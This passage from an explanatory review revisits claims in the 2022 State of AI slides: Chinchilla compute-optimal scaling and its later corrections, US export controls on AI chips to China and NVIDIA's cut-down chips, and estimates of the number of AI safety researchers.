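With the corrected constants, the predicted best model is almost exactly Chinchilla. Its predicted advantage over Gopher is about half as large but remains. The corrections therefore support the rule of thumb, even though they weaken the case for the published formula.

The Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data is still imprecise. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

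### Why Kaplan's answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan's team because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, but Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down. Another difference, noted on the slide, is that DeepMind used larger models. Later work supports model size as the explanation better than it supports the learning rate.

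Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, rebuilt Kaplan's experiment and corrected it one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the original setup gave a size exponent of 0.84. Kaplan's team had not counted the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a small share of the total for a large model but most of it for a very small one. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. The warm-up, the early period in which the learning rate rises, was also so long that small models could reach their best stopping point before it ended. Shortening it gave 0.60. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule matched to each run, as DeepMind had recommended, only moved the exponent to 0.57. Finally, they tuned the optimiser's settings for each model size and kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up. This gave 0.50,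 which matched DeepMind's result without using the schedule DeepMind had thought essential.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attributed more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team had excluded the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers. Embeddings make up about half the total in a model with ten million other parameters, but very little of it in a model of Chinchilla's size. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training runs at Kaplan's smaller scale, left out the embeddings as Kaplan had, and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

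The two papers differ on how much of the gap the count explains, since correcting it closed only about 40% of the gap in Porian's experiment. But both arrive at DeepMind's exponents without relying on DeepMind's explanation, which is strong support for those exponents.

### How well the rule has held up

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reported another problem with DeepMind's paper. Its parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs listed beside them. They redid the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 training tokens per parameter each time.

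The equation itself is more doubtful. It adds a size penalty to a text penalty, so the benefit of extra text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta and found that the two interact: growing both together helps more than the sum allows. The original equation does well in the middle of the tested range and worst for models with far too little or far too much text. Their version adds one exponent, $k$:

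$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

This cut the average error for models well beyond the fitted range from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own runs. An error of 5% on a loss of 2 is 0.1, more than the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. On a second set of runs, however, the same error fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The choice of equation matters most at the largest scales, where Videau and colleagues calculate that the ratios the two versions recommend differ a hundredfold.

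Tokens are a debatable unit for measuring training data because they have no standard length. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best model size scales with the number of bytes of text rather than tokens, so a developer whose tokens are longer should expect a different ratio of tokens to parameters. Data quality also matters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the best ratio had fewer tokens per parameter when the data was better. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices in fitting the curves may lead to significantly different conclusions.

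The slide's claim about the models of 2022 therefore holds, because 1 or 2 training tokens per parameter was too few under any of these corrections at the scale DeepMind tested. Twenty tokens per parameter is a decent estimate near that scale, but only a guess for much larger training budgets.

### Training small models for longer

A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of *training* compute. Few developers want exactly that. They want a model that is good enough and cheap to run, and every answer to a user costs about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. If a model handles $D_{\text{use}}$ tokens over its lifetime, the total bill is

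$$6ND + 2N D_{\text{use}}$$

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the way to reach a given loss with the least total computation, counting both training and use. A developer planning a 13-billion-parameter model that will process 2 trillion tokens in use could reach the same loss by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. Running the smaller model saves 2 × (6 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²² operations. The longer training offsets part of this, leaving a net saving of 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total. Heavier use favours an even smaller model trained on even more text. To match a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model when expecting 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training text.

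Moving away from the optimum also raises the loss only slightly at first, because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum. With the refitted constants, halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its training text raises the predicted loss by only 0.005, and the resulting model costs half as much to run.

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found no point where more text stopped helping. Only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, reached 10,000, and the gains slowed as the ratio rose. A formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated the benefit of extra text at extreme ratios.

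Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, is a well-known example. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta trained the Llama 3 family on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 for each of this model's 8 billion parameters. Training it took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla took. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have produced a model of about 77 billion parameters. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for the larger model and 2.02 for Llama 3 8B, but the true gap is probably wider because the formula underestimates loss at such high ratios of tokens to parameters. Llama 3 8B, however, costs about a tenth as much to run as the larger model would and fits on far more modest hardware. The largest Llama 3 model was trained on only 39 tokens per parameter.

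This argument for more text differs from the one on the slide and from the one behind the forecast of training on ten times Chinchilla's data. Meta trained the small Llama far past the point where more parameters would have been a better use of training compute than more text.

### When text runs short

Chinchilla's rule also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. DeepMind estimates that a compute-optimal model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs 216 trillion. A developer who runs out can train on the same text again, which helps for a while before the benefit levels off. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that the formula counts repeated text as if it were new.

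When the supply of text is fixed, developers with spare compute have to use it for more passes over the text, a larger model, or methods that stop the model from memorising the text. They can also paraphrase the text to make new training data, or train one model on another's output. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) replaces Chinchilla's single rule with three cases, depending on whether compute, data or model size is the limit. Chinchilla's rule applies when compute is the limit. When data is the limit, it may make sense to build a model that would be too large by DeepMind's standard, because developers can still add parameters but not text.

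Reinforcement learning is further from the problem that DeepMind solved. The model attempts a task and learns from rewards for good attempts. By 2023, Benaich was calling one form of it, in which the rewards reflect people's preferences, central to the best language models. The formula's constants can't be carried over, because they describe how well a model predicts existing text, and rewards measure something else. Training costs also differ, because the model must first generate each attempt, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A smaller model can therefore make more attempts for the same money, but a larger one may succeed more often, and the 20-to-1 ratio can't be used to choose between them.

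## US chip export controls and the number of AI safety researchers

A developer's training compute depends on which chips it can buy. On slide 91, Benaich and Hogarth report that the US government had ordered NVIDIA and AMD to stop exporting their latest AI chips to China. They doubted that Chinese chip companies could fill the gap, but expected China to speed up its own development. On slide 98, they write that they believed roughly 300 people were working full-time on AI safety.

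### Chip sales to China

On 26 August 2022, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 chip, the forthcoming H100, or any system containing them to China, Hong Kong or Russia. NVIDIA disclosed the order five days later in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022), the company warned that it might lose $400 million in a single quarter and might struggle to finish developing the H100. The government later authorised the exports needed for that development.

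The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security rarely uses, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) explains. In such a letter, the bureau tells a company that certain exports now need a licence because the goods might reach a military user. This lets the bureau act immediately, but the letter binds only the company that receives it.

The slide's main facts are correct, with one probable error about AMD. It lists the "M100 and M200" among the blocked chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*, AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 but believed the older MI100 was unaffected.

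On 7 October, four days before the deck came out, the bureau issued a general rule that applied to every company. The deck's text does not describe it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for any chip that met both of these conditions:

- **Transfer rate.** The chip can exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.
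- **Processing performance.** Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is at least 4,800.

The multiplication by bits puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip gets through more operations when the numbers are shorter. NVIDIA gives the A100's speed as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so both routes lead to the same score:

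$$312 \times 16 = 624 \times 8 = 4{,}992$$

That is 4% over the limit. The A100's link to other GPUs runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit for such links. The bureau evidently based its thresholds on this one chip.

The chip controls took effect on 21 October, and the bureau said it would refuse most licence applications. The rule also restricted chip-making equipment, supercomputers and some work by Americans for Chinese chip factories. A Chinese company that designs an advanced chip with American software now needs a US licence to send the design to a factory abroad. On the slide, Benaich and Hogarth doubted Chinese designers such as Biren partly because only TSMC, in Taiwan, could manufacture the most advanced chips. The rule also obstructed access to TSMC, which made their case stronger than they had stated.

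The official reasons for the rule were mostly military: nuclear weapons design, missiles, electronic warfare and surveillance. The slide offers some evidence of military demand. Researchers at CSET, a Washington policy institute, had studied 24 public contracts from Chinese army units and state defence companies in 2020, and found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips in them. But 97 chips would fit in about a dozen servers, whereas Stability AI alone had 4,000 A100s. Controls on bulk sales can slow the training of large models, but they are much less likely to stop an army from getting a hundred chips.

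NVIDIA responded with the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing score of 4,992 but a lower transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 needed no licence because the rule applied only to chips that met both its processing and transfer-rate conditions. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

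The slower link was a handicap for training large models. Developers divide the work among many chips that constantly exchange results, and the chips sit idle when the link is too slow. But engineers can rearrange the work so that less data crosses the link. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s, the equivalent cut-down version of the H100.

A year later the bureau conceded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable" training capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer-rate condition, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and the A800 now needed one. To stop buyers from combining many smaller chips, the bureau also added a limit on *performance density*, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now also needs a licence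 if it scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.

If a designer cuts a chip that scores 4,800 on 800 square millimetres into three equal parts, each part scores 1,600 on 267 square millimetres. The density stays at 6, so all three parts still need licences. Exporters could send a second tier of somewhat weaker chips to China if they notified the bureau first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

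NVIDIA (2023) listed the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers, among the affected products. The rule extended the licence requirement to dozens more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent wherever they operated, because the bureau had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reports that the rule was due to take effect after 30 days, but the government imposed it immediately on several of NVIDIA's chips.

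The next changes dealt with chips and equipment made outside the United States. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) brought more foreign-made goods under American jurisdiction. In January, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories more responsibility for checking whose designs they were making.

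NVIDIA had built another chip for China, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the company revealed that it needed a licence for the H20 too (Fortune, 2025). Its quarterly sales to customers with billing addresses in China fell to $2.8 billion, from $3.7 billion a year earlier. Billing addresses are a poor guide to where chips end up, though. NVIDIA billed $10.1 billion to Singapore in the same quarter but said the products almost always went elsewhere.

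The United States then loosened its policy. In December 2025, President Trump said that NVIDIA would be allowed to sell the H200, a far stronger chip than the A100, to approved Chinese customers. The next month, the bureau began considering applications for chips of that class case by case. According to a headline carried by Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, NVIDIA expected no revenue from China even with H200 sales approved.

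Benaich and Hogarth were right that Chinese suppliers would not soon replace NVIDIA. Chinese developers kept buying weakened American chips for more than two years, which they would have had little reason to do if equally good ones had been available at home. The slide also contains a warning that losing the best chips could "stall a large swath of Chinese industry". Work on language models, at least, did not stall, as Moonshot's short lag behind the closed models shows. But the warning was never fully tested, because the A800, H800 and H20 kept Chinese developers supplied.

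It is harder to establish whether the controls made China speed up. Well before the controls, China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, as the bureau itself pointed out in 2022. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls encourage Chinese alternatives, but he has a commercial interest in selling chips. The missing H200 revenue could result from Chinese buyers turning to domestic chips, or equally from the conditions that either government attached to the sales.

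### How many people work on AI safety

On slide 98, Benaich and Hogarth estimate that 300 people work full-time on AI safety, without explaining how they arrived at the number. In their launch post, they place all 300 "at large AI labs" and compare them with under 100 in the previous year's report. A reader would conclude that the large labs had tripled their safety staff in a year.

The number of AI safety researchers probably did not rise from under 100 to 300, because the two figures are for different groups. The figure of under 100 covered people working on long-term alignment at seven organisations, some of them academic. The 300 on slide 98 is for the whole field, including new non-profit groups. Benaich and Hogarth's 2021 summary gave a figure of fewer than 50 for the major laboratories alone.

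A count from the same year allows a fairer comparison. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) counts researchers at each organisation using staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and inquiries to people who worked there. It defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. It lists 20 technical safety staff at DeepMind, 20 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, a total of 55. Even the upper bounds for these three companies add up to 150, half the number in the launch post.

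The 2021 figure covered seven organisations. The seven largest on McAleese's technical list have 112 people between them, so no other seven on the list would have more. On roughly the same basis as in 2021, the number of researchers therefore grew from under 100 to not much more than 100, and most of the apparent tripling came from counting more of the field.

| Year | Source | People counted | Estimate |
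|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Benaich and Hogarth | Full-time at major laboratories | Under 50 |
| 2021 | Benaich and Hogarth | Long-term alignment at seven organisations | Under 100 |
| 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth | Full-time in the whole field | 300 |
| 2022 | McAleese | Technical / other FTEs | About 300 / 100 |
| 2025 | McAleese | Technical / other FTEs | About 600 / 500 |

Some of the growth was real, since six of the organisations on McAleese's 2022 list had been founded that year and together employed 40 people. McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by about 28% a year since 2000, a rate at which it would triple in four and a half years. This estimate relies on the rough assumption that each organisation had added staff evenly since its founding.

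None of the 2022 figures is precise. McAleese's technical entries add up to 277, rounded to 300 in the summary, with a stated range of 99 to 558. That range is too wide because it adds up every organisation's lower bound and then every upper bound, as if all the guesses could be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 200 to 375. The largest entry is a group of 80 people outside the listed organisations, most of them identified through posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

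McAleese also collected other people's estimates. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also estimated 300, with a range of 100 to 1,500, but its figure covered everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI. Others estimated that there were between 100 and 200 technical researchers. The deck's figure of 300 is therefore a reasonable estimate for the field, as long as it isn't read as a count of company staff.

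McAleese repeated the exercise in 2025 and found about 600 technical FTEs, double the 2022 figure, and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, five times the 2022 figure. The second comparison overstates growth, as the one in the launch post did, because at least ten organisations on the 2025 non-technical list, with more than 100 people between them, already existed in 2021 but were missing from the 2022 count. The technical comparison probably understates growth, since the 2025 list has no equivalent of the 80 people outside organisations, though it does count one group, Apart Research, twice.

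A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, objected more broadly that McAleese was in effect counting people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. Many academics do safety research without using the label, and the list left out several Chinese groups that do use it. The researcher also said that McAleese had credited the Berkeley centre with 10 technical FTEs when 18 would be more accurate. McAleese accepted the main point, replied that the total was meant as a proxy for the size of the field, and suggested adding a category for people outside these organisations. Other entries are too high. A member of a Cambridge centre listed at 25 FTEs thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of advanced AI.

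Counting research papers helps capture the work of people whom such lists miss. DeepSeek's V4 Flash model classified every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, using titles and abstracts. It classed 48 papers from 2022 as AI safety (1.0% of the total), 744 from 2025 (6.1%) and 999 from 2026 (8.3%), before counting NeurIPS for 2026. The number of safety papers thus rose more than fifteenfold from 2022 to 2025, while McAleese's technical count doubled.

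The number of safety researchers may not have grown that fast, because one person can write several papers and the classification is broad. Its largest subject is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. But much of the increase came from outside the specialist groups. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. A count based on safety organisations would therefore miss many of the people now publishing in the field.
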